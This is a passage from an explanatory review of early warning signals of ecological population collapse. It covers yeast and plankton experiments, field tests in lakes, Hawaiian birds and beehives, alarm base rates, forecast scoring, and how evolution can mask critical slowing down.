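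Tau can be low even when autocorrelation rises late in a decline, because it weighs every pair of days equally. In the yeast, the autocorrelation time changes little until the dilution passes 1,200. If a signal fluctuates at random for 13 days and then reaches a new high on each of the last three, its tau averages only 0.35, which is borderline significant for 16 values. The daily estimates are also noisy. With 20 cultures, the standard error is about 0.18 when the true autocorrelation is 0.6. Using autocorrelation in a fast decline probably requires more cultures or a test that gives more weight to the most recent days.

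Dai and colleagues note that the stable level was always falling in this design, so the cultures always approached it from above, which may have distorted the statistics.

### When recovery rate and resilience diverge

The difference between the two pressures led Dai and colleagues to look at what the signals track. They measured both recovery rate and resilience from the cultures' daily growth. The recovery rate, λ, comes from the growth of cultures near the stable level. If a culture is 1,000 cells above that level today and 600 above it tomorrow, λ is −ln(0.6), or about 0.5 a day.

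Close to a fold, recovery rate and resilience are both proportional to the square root of the remaining distance to the threshold, so they decline together. This relation mathematically justifies using slow recovery as a sign of lost resilience, but it holds only near the fold. Further away, the relation depends on the type of pressure, which is why the signals were stronger under dilution than under sucrose shortage. Under a third pressure, a constant level of salt, their strength was between the two.

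When two pressures change at once, a population's resilience and recovery rate can move in opposite directions. Dai and colleagues simulated yeast whose carrying capacity (the number of cells the medium can support) fell by 70% while the dilution dropped from 1,000 to 600. The population lost resilience while its recovery rate rose, so the warning signals would have faded as it became more fragile. The researchers compare this to a wild species that keeps losing habitat while people kill fewer of its members.

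The logistic population behaves the same way. At a daily removal of 0.3, with room for 1,000 animals, it settles at 500 and λ is 0.3. If half the habitat disappears and the removal falls to 0.2, the population settles at 333 and λ rises to 0.4. The autocorrelation falls from 0.74 to 0.67, which looks like an improvement, but a flood that can drown 400 animals would now kill the whole population instead of leaving 100 survivors.

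Frequent small shocks can also cause extinction, and a higher recovery rate helps protect against them. Dai and colleagues note that when such shocks are weak, the risk depends on a barrier proportional to the recovery rate λ times the square of the resilience. In the logistic example this product falls by about 40%, because the faster recovery does not make up for the smaller population.

The evidence that resilience and recovery rate can move in opposite directions comes from the model, because the team never changed two pressures on the same cultures at once. They did measure pairs of conditions where one had higher resilience and the other a higher recovery rate, so the simulated path is plausible. They add that a single pressure could in principle have the same effect, although they did not observe this in yeast. Observers can therefore take a fall in autocorrelation as a good sign only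 if no other pressure has changed in the meantime.

It may be possible to predict which pressures give weak signals. The yeast model was crude. It represented the loss of sugar only as a lower carrying capacity or slower growth at low density, but it still reproduced the difference between dilution and sucrose. Dai and colleagues therefore suggest that rough models of other species could be informative too.

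### Cyanobacteria under strong light

Veraart, Faassen and colleagues (2012), in *Recovery rates reflect distance to a tipping point in a living system*, disturbed a population of cyanobacteria and watched it recover. Strong light can damage these photosynthetic bacteria. A dense culture shades itself, but cells in a sparse one receive the full light and may die faster than they divide. Above a critical light level, the whole population collapses.

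Recovery from small disturbances slowed as the light approached the critical level, over a large range of conditions rather than just before the collapse. The autocorrelation of the culture's ordinary fluctuations also rose.

Veraart and colleagues concluded that chance variation rules out predicting when the collapse will happen. They suggest using the signals to rank systems from resilient to fragile, which is enough for some decisions, such as which of ten fish stocks to protect first. Dai and colleagues accept that Veraart's experiment measured warning signals under controlled conditions, but object that here too nobody had determined the tipping point directly by experiment. *Nature* also published a corrigendum to the Veraart paper, which is worth reading before reusing its numbers.

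The same team, Faassen, Veraart and colleagues, later ran the process in both directions. In *Hysteresis in an experimental phytoplankton population* (2015), they found that a light-stressed population recovered late when conditions improved, as theory predicts for a fold. But during the experiment the cells adjusted their physiology to strong light, left the predicted path and avoided extinction. Although this adjustment was not heritable adaptation, it spoils a forecast in the same way. The team also warns that a population that responds slowly may not yet show the state it is heading for, so a culture can look healthy for some time after its stable level has disappeared.

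### Recovery across connected populations

Measuring how long a population takes to recover requires repeated counts. In *Slower recovery in space before collapse of connected populations* (2013), Dai, Korolev and Gore tried measuring recovery over distance instead. They linked neighbouring yeast cultures in a row by moving cells between them. If one end of the row borders a bad patch, density is low there and returns to normal over a distance they called the recovery length.

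The recovery length increased substantially before the populations collapsed. The usual signals from fluctuations also rose, but less than in isolated cultures, possibly because migration evened out differences between neighbours. Observers should therefore expect weaker signals from well-connected populations.

As collapse nears, the recovery length should change less than the recovery time, as should the distance over which neighbouring patches resemble each other. But a single survey across a visible boundary, such as the edge of a fished area, can measure the recovery length. The survey needs a healthy area for comparison, so the method is of little use when the whole range is in decline.

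### Forecasting the tipping point from recovery rates

Slower recovery alone does not show how much more pressure a population can take before it collapses. In *Rate of recovery from perturbations as a means to forecast future stability*, Ghadami, Gourgou and Epureanu (2018) tried to forecast that threshold in yeast without a model of the species.

The method uses the growth rate at each density instead of one recovery rate near the stable level. In the logistic example, a population at a density of 500 grows by 20% a day when the removal is 0.1 and by 10% when it is 0.2. Extending the line through these two points to zero growth gives a removal of 0.3, which is the pressure at which the population settles at 500. Repeating this for other densities gives the stable levels at pressures that nobody has yet applied.

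The shape of the resulting curve also indicates the type of tipping point. In the logistic model, densities near zero withstand the most pressure, so the population shrinks smoothly as pressure rises. In yeast, an intermediate density withstands the most dilution, and no density can persist above that dilution, so the tipping point is a fold.

Ghadami and colleagues started yeast cultures below their stable level at dilutions of 1,200 and 1,300 and recorded how they grew back. They ran six to ten experiments at each dilution, with seven replicates each. From these recoveries they forecast a fold, the threshold for collapse, at a dilution of 1,582. In direct tests, yeast persisted at 1,400 and died out at 1,600, and a growth model fitted to the data put the threshold at about 1,505.

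The forecast threshold is only 5% higher than the fitted model's. But the last measurements were taken at a dilution of 1,300, which leaves a margin of 282 units under the forecast and 205 under the model. A manager relying on the forecast would have overestimated the remaining margin by more than a third. The fitted threshold is uncertain, as Ghadami and colleagues stress, so the true error may be smaller or larger. They expect forecasts to be most accurate near the measured conditions and less accurate towards the tipping point.

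The method forecasts resilience as well as the threshold. At a dilution of 1,400, it gave a stable density of 57,500 cells per microlitre and a critical density of 24,800, so a culture at that dilution should survive a sudden loss of up to 57% of its cells.

The team also ran the forecast in reverse, introducing yeast at dilutions of 1,800, 1,700 and 1,600, where every culture died out. From the speed of the decline, they estimated that survival would become possible at a dilution of 1,547. They think this method could be useful for disease outbreaks and cancer, where the concern is that a small population suddenly becomes able to grow large. After clearing an area of a pest, someone might also use it to estimate how far control can be relaxed before a large reintroduction would take hold.

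The method's main difficulty is that it needs large disturbances, and one that is too large can push the population below its critical density and cause the collapse that the experimenter wanted to forecast. Like Wissel's extrapolation, the method can also give misleading results if the population evolves between measurements.

### Which signals worked, and how early

The coefficient of variation has performed best in yeast, and autocorrelation was reliable mainly in experiments with many replicates or constant pressure.

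| Experiment | Populations | Signals | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water fleas, food cut monthly | 30, plus 30 controls | All four statistics changed | Up to 110 days before the estimated tipping point |
| Yeast at fixed dilutions | At least 46 per dilution | Coefficient of variation and autocorrelation time rose, skewness did not change | From a dilution of about 1,000 and 1,200 respectively, with collapse near 1,600 |
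| Yeast, dilution raised daily | 20, plus controls | Coefficient of variation rose steadily, autocorrelation time only late | At least 3 days |
| Yeast, sucrose cut daily | 20, plus controls | Coefficient of variation rose, no significant trend in autocorrelation time | Before collapse, but weaker than under dilution |
| Yeast recovering from large losses | 6 to 10 experiments of 7 replicates per dilution | Growth slowed at every density | Threshold forecast from dilutions of 1,200 and 1,300 |

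*No evidence of critical slowing down in two endangered Hawaiian honeycreepers* notes that most published research finds little consistency between signals in the same study, which is odd given that many of them are mathematically related. The yeast results suggest two reasons. The coefficient of variation starts to rise at a lower pressure than the autocorrelation because it responds to a falling average as well as to slow recovery, and the autocorrelation is noisier when there are few replicates. Disagreement between the two is therefore weak evidence against an approaching collapse.

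The lead times in the table depend heavily on how fast the experimenter raised the pressure. If the coefficient of variation starts to rise at a dilution of 1,000 and the population collapses at 1,600, increasing the dilution by 10% a day leaves five days of warning, and increasing it by 1% a day leaves 47. *Including trait-based early warning signals helps predict population collapse* likewise reports that forecasts of crashes in a microscopic predator were better when its food declined slowly.

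Dai and colleagues discarded 16 of their 36 replicates in the rising-pressure experiments because those cultures sat on the edges of the plates, where densities can differ systematically. With all 36 included, the trends looked similar but the increases were larger. A culture that always gets slightly too little medium stays below the group average, which raises the variance and autocorrelation across the group even if recovery has not slowed. Field biologists who pool counts from several sites face the same problem, and permanent differences are likely to be greater between sites than between wells on a plate.

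The underfed flea populations lacked a baseline, so the controls provided one. In the yeast controls, where the pressure did not change, the signals stayed flat over the same weeks, so ageing cultures or gradual changes in handling are unlikely to have caused the rise seen under changing pressure.

These experiments do not establish how often the signals fail, because each team chose a species and a pressure for which theory predicted a signal. *Phase transition behaviour in yeast and bacterial populations under stress* mentions other studies in which populations declined without any sign of critical slowing down. Some of the support for the signals is also indirect. Jarvis, McCann and colleagues (2016), in *Early warning signals detect critical impacts of experimental warming*, tested a warming threshold experimentally, but the slowing they found near it occurred in a model built from measured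 growth rates.

The older experiments relied on population counts alone and got their best results by comparing dozens of populations on the same day. Newer experiments collect other data as well. Cerini, Jackson and colleagues (2025), in *Multivariate signals of population collapse in a high‐throughput ecological experiment*, used automated monitoring to follow the behaviour and body form of a single-celled organism as a pollutant drove its population to collapse.

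## Checking whether a signal can be trusted

The laboratory teams knew their populations were heading for a tipping point because they had set the pressure themselves. An observer with a field record usually does not know whether a collapse is coming, or whether the population's recovery from disturbances would slow beforehand.

### Collapses that give no warning

A single large shock can cause a population to collapse even if its recovery from small disturbances has not slowed. Boettiger and colleagues describe lakes where regular floods switch an invasive water plant between dense and sparse cover, and no statistic computed from the plant's abundance could predict a flood. Chance events inside a population can have the same effect as an outside shock. The signals may still help identify which populations would collapse after a shock, but they cannot predict when the shock will come.

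A population can also collapse because pressure changes too fast for it to follow, which is called rate-induced collapse. For example, the fish in a 100-hectare lake might settle at ten per hectare and die out below six. If the lake slowly doubles in size, the fish multiply and fill it. If a flood doubles it in a week, the density drops to five per hectare and the fish die out, even though the larger lake could have supported 2,000. If growth depends only on density, the recovery rate is the same at every lake size, so there is no critical slowing down to detect.

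For such cases, Du Plessis and colleagues suggest estimating where the critical level is moving and measuring how far the population is from it. This requires a model of the population and a forecast of the pressure, whereas the usual signals were meant to work without either. A population may also survive if the pressure passes the tipping point but returns quickly enough, which they call a safe overshoot.

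Even when a population approaches a fold gradually, observers can miss the warning signals if they count the wrong animals. Boettiger and colleagues describe a model with juveniles, adults and predators in which signals appeared only in the juvenile counts, and only when random shocks hit the juveniles alone. When the same shocks hit all three groups, no signal appeared. In another model, a small increase in environmental variability wiped out the top predator of a food chain with no prior change in the variance or skewness of any species.

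The signals can also appear when no collapse is coming. A population that declines smoothly under rising predation may recover more slowly for a while, so its variance and autocorrelation rise to a peak and then fall. Before the peak, this rise can look the same as the approach to a tipping point.

Rare, very large shocks can also cause a false rise in variance. Layritz, Rammig and colleagues (2025), in *Early warning signs for tipping points in systems with non-Gaussian α-stable noise*, propose replacing the variance with a scale parameter, which measures the width of the distribution and stays finite however heavy the tails are. In their simulations under constant conditions, the scale parameter settled down but the variance did not. They also proved that the scale parameter rises as recovery slows in a simple linear model. An analyst who sees occasional extreme counts could compute both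 and distrust a rise that appears only in the variance.

### When the signals fall before a collapse

A single pressure may make a population recover faster while also making it more fragile, as Dai and colleagues suspected. Titus, Gelbaum and Watson (2019) model such a case in *Critical speeding up as an early warning signal of regime switching*. In their model, a species with a strong Allee effect loses territory to a competitor. Its stable and critical population levels are both proportional to its territory, so the gap between them narrows as the territory shrinks. The animals also become more crowded and breed faster, so the recovery rate rises. Halving the territory halves the gap and doubles the recovery rate.

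In 5,000 simulations the variance and autocorrelation both fell by more than half, yet no population lasted beyond 871 units of time. The gap shrank faster than the fluctuations did. With the model's settings, it falls from about ten times the standard deviation of the counts at the start to a little over three times by time 871.

This result depends on the size of the shocks staying constant as the population shrinks. If each shock killed a fixed share of the animals instead, the fluctuations would shrink faster than the gap, so the population would become less likely to cross the critical level by chance.

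### How fast the pressure rises and how long the record is

A record that covers too few recoveries can hide critical slowing down. van der Bolt, van Nes and Scheffer (2021), in *No warning for slow transitions*, simulated an overharvested population at several response speeds, with 100 runs at each. They tested whether the signals rose more in the 2,500 points before each collapse than in randomised series with the same overall pattern of fluctuations. The test detected about 95% of collapses in the fastest populations and about 40% in populations that responded five times more slowly.

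The record needs to be long relative to the recovery time. Thirty seconds of data are enough to study how a standing person keeps their balance, because each correction takes about a third of a second. Several decades may be too short for the deep ocean.

Increasing the pressure faster has a similar effect. When van der Bolt and colleagues spread an increase in harvesting over about 4,000 time steps, the signals rose significantly in every run, but detection fell to 60–68% of runs when they compressed the same increase into about 500 steps.

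Clements and Ozgul (2016), in *Rate of forcing and the forecastability of critical transitions*, seem at first to contradict this. They simulated 1,100 populations in each of two models, one with a fold bifurcation and one with a transcritical bifurcation. When they analysed the whole record up to the collapse, signals were stronger if the pressure increased slowly, because there was more data. When they kept only the last 240 points of each record, signals were stronger if the pressure increased quickly, except for the standard deviation in the transcritical model, which hardly changed with the speed.

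In the logistic population, autocorrelation rises more over a record of fixed length when pressure increases quickly. Suppose an observer has 100 days of counts and the daily removal has just reached 0.5. If it rose by 0.004 a day, it started at 0.1, and the lag-1 autocorrelation should have climbed from 0.61 to 0.90. If it rose by 0.0005 a day, it started at 0.45, and the autocorrelation should have climbed only from 0.86 to 0.90, because the population was already close to collapse when the counts began. Both populations are now equally close to collapse.

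A flat signal in a short record can mean that the population is safe or that it was in trouble throughout the record. The level of autocorrelation helps tell these apart, because 0.9 in daily counts implies a slow recovery whether or not it has risen recently. Trend tests such as Kendall's tau ignore this level. In the constant populations that Clements and Ozgul simulated, short records also gave widely scattered values of tau, which made false alarms more likely.

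Arkilanian, Clements and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of time series length and resolution*, measured record length in generations. They simulated collapses and repeatedly dropped the earliest count to see when the signals failed. They also reanalysed experiments that had reduced the food of *Didinium*, a single-celled predator, at three speeds. Shorter records weakened the signals, but less frequent sampling did not consistently weaken them. They suggest that signals based on counts need a record of at least five to ten generations.

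That minimum is lenient because Arkilanian and colleagues counted a failure only when tau was zero or negative, and a stable population has a positive tau about half the time. Five to ten generations may be enough for the signals to trend in the right direction, but a test that also limits false alarms needs much more data. The 72 daily counts per window in the logistic calculation are a better guide. A monitoring programme with a limited budget is better off starting early than counting more often.

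### Lakes

In *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*, O'Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023) tested the signals on long-term plankton records from nine lakes. To decide which lakes had crossed a tipping point, they first examined each lake's total phytoplankton (algae) and total zooplankton (small animals) for an abrupt shift over time, a matching jump in response to temperature and nutrients, and two distinct levels of abundance. They also looked for signs that the return path differed from the outward one.

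Only four of the 18 plankton records met these criteria. Some of the others had shifted abruptly, but without evidence of a tipping point. Within a single lake, the algae could cross a tipping point while the animals did not. The team calls its classification a best guess because observations alone cannot prove the mechanism.

They then applied the signals to individual plankton groups, which gave 44 series from before a tipping point and 242 others. To give the signals the best chance of working, they removed trends and seasons with whichever method worked best on the collapsing series. Combining several species and using a window that grows over time gave the best results, with 59% of cases correct in monthly data and 71% in yearly data, though both uncertainty ranges included 50%. The standard approach, a sliding window on one species, was correct in only 29% of cases in yearly data.

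A high detection rate means little without the false-alarm rate. EWSNet, a machine-learning model that estimates the probability of a tipping point, detected 92% of the collapsing monthly series but also raised an alarm in about 80% of the others. After the team rescaled its training data, the model detected only 12% of collapses but correctly cleared 77% of the rest.

O'Brien and colleagues scored the collapsing series separately, and the methods that did best on these averaged only 53–54% correct. This weakens the defence that most lake changes were not tipping points, so theory predicted no warning. The team agrees, however, that this problem hampered earlier tests. A stronger defence is that the team could not know which plankton groups should carry the signal, and used them all. Yearly averages are also very coarse for algae that can divide within days. The test therefore provides little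 evidence about a well-chosen species with frequent counts, but it fairly represents what a lake manager could do with existing records.

### Hawaiian forest birds

The Hawaiʻi creeper and the Hawaiʻi ʻākepa are endangered songbirds living in a refuge on the island of Hawaiʻi. Biologists disagreed about whether the introduced Japanese white-eye, a competitor whose numbers surged from 2000, had pushed them into decline. *No evidence of critical slowing down in two endangered Hawaiian honeycreepers* looked for early warning signals in annual population estimates from 1987 to 2012, using windows of 13 and six years.

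Kendall's tau never exceeded 0.43 for autocorrelation, variance or skewness. One of the 18 results suggested a trend, which was a rise in the creeper's autocorrelation in the six-year windows. The team concluded that neither population seemed to be slowing down or declining.

This case can't show whether the signals predict collapse, because there was no confirmed collapse to predict. The absence of a signal is also only weak evidence that the birds were safe. For six counts and an autocorrelation near zero, the formula in Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen gives a standard error of about 0.4, so only a very large change could have stood out. The fairly steady population estimates are better evidence that the birds were safe.

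### Honey bee colonies

Hive sensors can record temperature every few minutes, so they seem to solve the shortage of data. Bees keep a healthy hive near 35 °C in summer, and earlier researchers proposed hive temperature as a source of warning signals. In *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (November 2026), Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues tested the idea in models and real hives.

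All three colony models collapsed through a transcritical bifurcation as more foraging bees died, so theory predicted an early warning signal. In simulations of one model, variance and autocorrelation rose significantly only with about 1,600 days of data at each of ten death rates. With 365 days at each, no lasting signal appeared at any sampling frequency tested. Conditions in a hive change with the seasons, so nobody could collect 1,600 days of data under constant conditions.

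The field data came from ten hives in northern Italy in 2018. Five had natural infestations of *Varroa* mites and five received treatment against them. Sensors recorded the temperature every 20 minutes from August to November. Four of the infested colonies collapsed, while the fifth and all the treated ones survived.

The team scored each signal by the area under its ROC curve (AUC). This curve plots the share of collapses the signal detects against the share of survivors it wrongly flags, as the alarm threshold changes. An AUC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

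| Trend used as a signal | AUC, daily averages | AUC, 20-minute readings |
|---|---|---|
| Rising variance | 0.32 | 0.53 |
| Rising autocorrelation | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Falling mean temperature | 0.57 | 0.66 |

With so few colonies, chance alone can easily move an AUC by 0.2 in either direction, so even 0.66 may be luck. Variance and autocorrelation often rose in the hives that collapsed, as theory predicts, but they also rose in hives that survived. Some jumps in the signals occurred on days when people handled the sensors.

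The alarms were even less useful. Proverbio and colleagues picked the threshold that best separated collapsed from surviving colonies in these same data, which overstates how well the alarms work. Even so, with daily averages, falling mean temperature triggered a lasting alarm in two of the four colonies that collapsed and in all six that survived. With 20-minute readings, it triggered one in all ten colonies.

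Temperature was also a poor substitute for the number of bees. In several hives it stayed steady while the colony shrank, and in others it fell while the colony held its size or grew. The study tested one indirect measurement over a single season, and the signals might do better on direct counts of bees. Proverbio and colleagues also argue that an imperfect alert a month early could help a beekeeper who can still act. That is true if the alert distinguishes between hives, because an alert in every hive gives the beekeeper no reason to treat one rather than another.

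### How often an alarm is right

Suppose 5% of populations are near collapse, and a test detects 70% of them but wrongly flags 20% of the rest. Among 1,000 populations, the test would correctly flag 35 of the 50 near collapse and wrongly flag 190 of the other 950. Only 35 of the 225 alarms, about 16%, would be correct.

The share depends heavily on how common collapse is among the monitored populations, which is called the base rate.

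| Populations near collapse | Alarms that are right | Near collapse despite no alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 0.4% |
| 5% | 16% | 2% |
| 20% | 47% | 9% |
| 50% | 78% | 27% |

Defenders of the signals can reasonably use the table to answer the complaint about false alarms, because managers do not choose populations to monitor at random. Among fish stocks already under heavy fishing, the base rate may be 20% or more, and an alarm is then worth investigating. But the table also shows that having no alarm is less reassuring in such a group.

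The assumed test is more accurate than any signal in the lake study. The best all-round signal in that study detected 62–70% of tipping points and wrongly flagged about half of the other series. At a base rate of 5%, only about 7% of its alarms would be right. Checking several signals at once helps less than it might seem, because variance and autocorrelation calculated from the same counts tend to be wrong at the same time.

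In this setting, the prosecutor's fallacy is confusing the share of collapses that had a warning with the share of warnings that lead to collapse. The name comes from the courtroom error of arguing that someone who matches the evidence must be guilty because an innocent person would rarely match it. Proverbio and colleagues note that most theoretical work concerns how often a signal precedes a collapse, while a decision depends on how often a collapse follows a signal.

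Studying only past collapses makes the error worse. Consider 1,000 populations under constant pressure, each with a small risk of dying out through a run of bad years. Such a run is a long, deep fluctuation, so it tends to raise variance and autocorrelation just before extinction. Suppose 20 populations die out this way and 12 of them show a rising signal, as do 196 of the 980 survivors. A researcher who studies only the extinct populations finds a rising signal in 60% of them. But only 12 of the 208 populations with a rising signal died out, about 6%, and none of the 208 was approaching a tipping point.

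To avoid this bias, a test needs records of populations that survived as well as of those that collapsed. The honey bee and lake studies included both. Much of the earlier literature did not, according to O'Brien and colleagues, so its success rates are probably too high. The analyst also needs a base rate, which Du Plessis and colleagues suggest taking from models, records of past collapses or structured expert judgement.

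### Turning a trend into a forecast

A warning that a population will collapse at some unspecified time can never be wrong. Du Plessis and colleagues therefore argue for forecasts with a fixed time horizon, such as "this population will collapse within 150 days". In one method they discuss, the analyst estimates the recovery rate over time and extends its trend to the end of the horizon. If the extended value falls below a chosen threshold, the analyst forecasts a collapse.

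Suppose the recovery rate λ in the logistic population is now 0.3 and falling by 0.002 a day. In 30 days it should be 0.24, so the 30-day forecast is survival. In 160 days it would be below zero, so the 160-day forecast is collapse. Near a fold, the analyst would extrapolate the squared recovery rate instead, as Wissel proposed. Setting the threshold for forecasting collapse above zero catches more collapses but also causes more false alarms.

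Extending the trend fails if the pressure changes direction or speed, if the population is still too far from the tipping point for the straight line to hold, or if a different process starts to control the recovery. Du Plessis and colleagues add that there is no accepted way to calculate the probability that the method's assumptions hold, so forecasters should state those assumptions with the forecast.

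Once forecasts have a deadline, analysts can score them. One measure, informedness, is the share of collapses detected plus the share of survivors correctly cleared, minus one. Guessing scores zero and a perfect test scores one. The invented test with 70% detection and 20% false alarms scores 0.5, and EWSNet's first version scores 0.12 on the monthly lake data. Informedness is good for comparing methods because it does not depend on the base rate, but for the same reason a test can score well even if most of its alarms in a healthy group are false.

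The Brier score does reflect the base rate. It is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, with collapse counted as 1 and survival as 0, so lower is better. Suppose that in the group where 5% are near collapse, exactly those 5% collapse within the horizon. A forecaster who ignores the signals and always gives a 5% chance scores 0.048. One who gives 16% after an alarm and 2% otherwise scores 0.044, which is slightly better. One who gives 100% after an alarm and 0% otherwise scores 0.205, more than four times the score from ignoring the signals.

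### Weighing the cost of acting

A forecast with little skill can still be worth having if a missed collapse does far more harm than a false alarm. Boettiger and colleagues accept that many false alarms may be tolerable in that case. But the same reasoning limits how much a warning can be worth. Du Plessis and colleagues point out that if an action has no drawbacks and can only help, the manager should take it without waiting for a signal.

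In the invented test, whether an alarm should change a manager's decision depends on how much a collapse would cost compared with the action to prevent it. If the action always works, then after an alarm, when the chance of collapse is 16%, acting is worthwhile if the collapse would cost more than about 6 times as much as the action. Without an alarm the chance is 2%, and acting is worthwhile only if the collapse would cost more than about 52 times as much. Between those two ratios, the manager should act only if the alarm sounds. Above 52, it is better to protect every population, and below 6, to protect none. If the action works only half the time, both limits double.

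A beekeeper whose mite treatment costs much less than a colony may well be above the upper limit. Treating all the hives would then make sense even if hive temperature gave a much better warning than it did in Italy.

Even when the costs justify an action, the warning can come too late for it to work. The warning has to precede the tipping point by at least the time needed to decide plus the time the action needs to take effect. If closing a fishery takes two years of negotiation and the stock needs another year to respond, a two-year warning is too late unless the stock can survive briefly passing the tipping point. Forecasting further ahead gives more time to act, but the forecasts are less reliable. Du Plessis and colleagues therefore expect people with different responsibilities to need different forecast horizons and alarm thresholds for the same population.

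Acting on a warning also makes it harder to check. If a manager cuts the harvest after an alarm and the stock survives, nobody can tell whether the alarm was false or the cut worked. The warnings that people take most seriously may therefore provide the least evidence about whether the method works. Simulations can partly help, because an analyst can run the same population with and without the action. Where there are many similar populations, leaving some untreated after an alarm would give a more direct answer, if the owners can accept losing them.

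## How adaptation changes the signals in models

Almost every calculation so far has treated the animals as fixed, so a change in the recovery rate meant a change in the pressure or the habitat. But when a population evolves, its recovery rate can change even if its surroundings stay the same. Counts that fluctuate little may then mean that the danger has passed, or that the population is still keeping up but running out of the heritable variation it needs. Counts that fluctuate a lot may mean only that the population is evolving. These cases call for different responses, but counts alone are often not enough to tell them apart.

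### Resistance that removes the danger

In the removal model, let s be the average animal's resistance, meaning the share of removals it escapes. The population then loses a share h(1 − s) each day instead of h, and the recovery rate becomes

λ = r − h(1 − s)

Resistance s moves the tipping point from h = r to h = r/(1 − s). Suppose, with invented numbers, that r = 0.6 and h = 0.5. Without resistance, λ is 0.1, the lag-1 autocorrelation is 0.90, and the population is 167 in a habitat that could hold 1,000. If resistance evolves to 0.6, the effective removal falls to 0.2 a day, λ rises to 0.4, the autocorrelation falls to 0.67, and the population grows to 667. The tipping point rises from a removal of 0.6 a day to 1.5.

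The signal has faded because the population is safer. A farmer who relied on the old threshold and raised removal to 0.65 to eradicate a pest would now leave 567 animals alive.

If resistance evolves as fast as the pressure rises, the signal never appears. Suppose removal rises from 0.1 to 0.5 while resistance rises from 0 to 0.8. The effective removal is 0.1 at both ends, and if resistance keeps pace in between, the autocorrelation stays at 0.61 throughout. Wissel's extrapolation would give a horizontal line, which implies that no amount of pressure could cause a collapse, but the true threshold at a resistance of 0.8 is a removal of 3.

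Resistance of this kind delays the warning and the collapse together. If resistance cannot exceed 0.8, then once it reaches that limit, any further rise in pressure lowers λ again, at a fifth of the original rate. At a removal of 2, λ is 0.2 and the autocorrelation is 0.82, with a third of the distance to collapse still to go. For adaptation to mask the collapse, the population has to depend on something that can run out without slowing its recovery much beforehand.

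### Masking by a shrinking stock of variation

Heritable variation is the obvious candidate. A population's best trait value can keep moving, as in a warming lake, where the ideal heat tolerance for fish rises every generation. *Rapid evolution of quantitative traits* describes the standard model of this situation, analysed by Lynch, Lande and Bürger, in which the best value moves at a steady rate k.

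Two rules are enough to work out how adaptation changes the signals. First, growth falls by lag²/(2V), where the lag is the distance between the average trait and the optimum. The larger V is, the less a given lag reduces growth. Second, the average trait evolves towards the optimum at speed G × lag/V, where G is the heritable variation and lag/V is the steepness of the loss in growth. Arnscheidt and Rothman (2022) use the same two rules to model an evolving population in *Rate-induced collapse in evolutionary systems*.

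A population that starts at the optimum at first evolves more slowly than the optimum moves, so the lag grows. The growing lag strengthens selection and speeds up evolution until the trait moves as fast as the optimum. This happens when G × lag/V = k, so the lag settles at kV/G. The lag then lowers the population's growth rate by k²V/(2G²), so halving the variation G makes the loss four times as large.

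The table illustrates this with k = 0.05, V = 10 and an uncrowded growth rate of r = 0.5 per generation. Crowding follows the logistic model, so the recovery rate is r minus the loss. Observers count the population once per generation.

| Heritable variation G | Lag behind the optimum | Growth lost | Recovery rate | Lag-1 autocorrelation | Generations for the trait to settle (V/G) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
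| 0.5 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.64 | 20 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.74 | 40 |
| 0.125 | 4 | 0.80 | −0.30 | none, the population dies out | 80 |

Halving the variation once reduces the population's recovery rate by a third but raises the autocorrelation only from 0.64 to 0.74. Halving it again drives the population extinct. By the sampling formula used for the logistic example, detecting that rise in autocorrelation would take about 770 counts in each window, and few programmes that monitor organisms larger than microbes last for 770 generations.

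The signal is weak but present. Recovery slows to zero if the variation, G, declines very gradually past its critical value, which is 0.158 with these numbers. But G may not decline gradually, and the counts respond late when it falls. If G drops suddenly from 0.25 to 0.125, perhaps because a disease kills most of the animals and the survivors are close relatives, the lag takes about 70 generations to grow from 2 to the fatal value of 3.16, so any warning has to appear within those 70 counts.

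The counts also give some warning in the logistic version, because the stable level falls from 90% of what the habitat can hold to 60% as G falls from 0.5 to 0.25. Counts may not give this warning in other populations. If a fixed number of nest sites limits the population and every surplus animal leaves or dies, the count stays at the number of sites as long as the growth rate is well above zero. At a growth rate of 0.30, such a population makes up a loss of a quarter of its animals within one generation, so ordinary shocks do not show up in the next count. Both the average count and the autocorrelation could look healthy until the growth rate was almost zero.

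### When the loss of variation feeds on itself

The table assumes that G stays constant while the trait settles. In a small population G falls, because chance removes about 1/(2N) of the genetic variation each generation, where N is the number of breeding animals. A shrinking population loses variation faster, which makes it adapt more slowly and shrink further. Biologists call this feedback an extinction vortex.

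Adding the feedback to the same illustration gives a better idea of what an observer would see. Suppose the habitat holds 100 breeding animals, G starts at 0.5, and no mutation or immigration replaces the lost variation.

| Generation | Heritable variation G | Stable population | Recovery rate | Lag-1 autocorrelation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 90 | 0.45 | 0.64 |
| 50 | 0.38 | 86 | 0.43 | 0.65 |
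| 100 | 0.28 | 77 | 0.38 | 0.68 |
| 150 | 0.19 | 60 | 0.30 | 0.74 |
| 170 | 0.16 | 50 | 0.25 | 0.78 |
| 190 | 0.13 | 35 | 0.17 | 0.84 |
| 210 | 0.08 | 12 | 0.06 | 0.94 |

The stable level reaches zero at about generation 217. The variation drops below its critical value of 0.158 at about generation 172, and from then on the population cannot persist at the current speed of change, even though half of it remains and the autocorrelation is only 0.78. An observer comparing the first 50 counts with the 50 counts before generation 170 would be looking for a rise of about 0.1 in an estimate whose error is about 0.14. The fall in numbers from 90 to 50 would be much better evidence than any of the warning signals.

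Mutation and immigration would slow or stop the loss of variation, and in a population of thousands, chance would remove variation too slowly to matter on this timescale. Random shocks, which the illustration leaves out, would probably drive a population of 12 extinct before generation 217.

The illustration also suggests that masking should be worst in slow-breeding species, which can go from a mild signal to extinction in one step. With an uncrowded growth rate of 1 per generation instead of 0.5, the population with G = 0.125 survives with a recovery rate of 0.2 and an autocorrelation of 0.82, up from 0.39 at G = 0.5. A fast-breeding species therefore lives long enough to show a strong signal. *Eco-evolutionary processes underlying early warning signals of population declines* found that such factors affect the strength of the signals. It also modelled plasticity, an animal's ability to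 adjust its traits within its own lifetime. In the lag calculation, plasticity should differ from genetic variation because it shortens the lag at once, without waiting for selection.

### When adaptation fails before growth reaches zero

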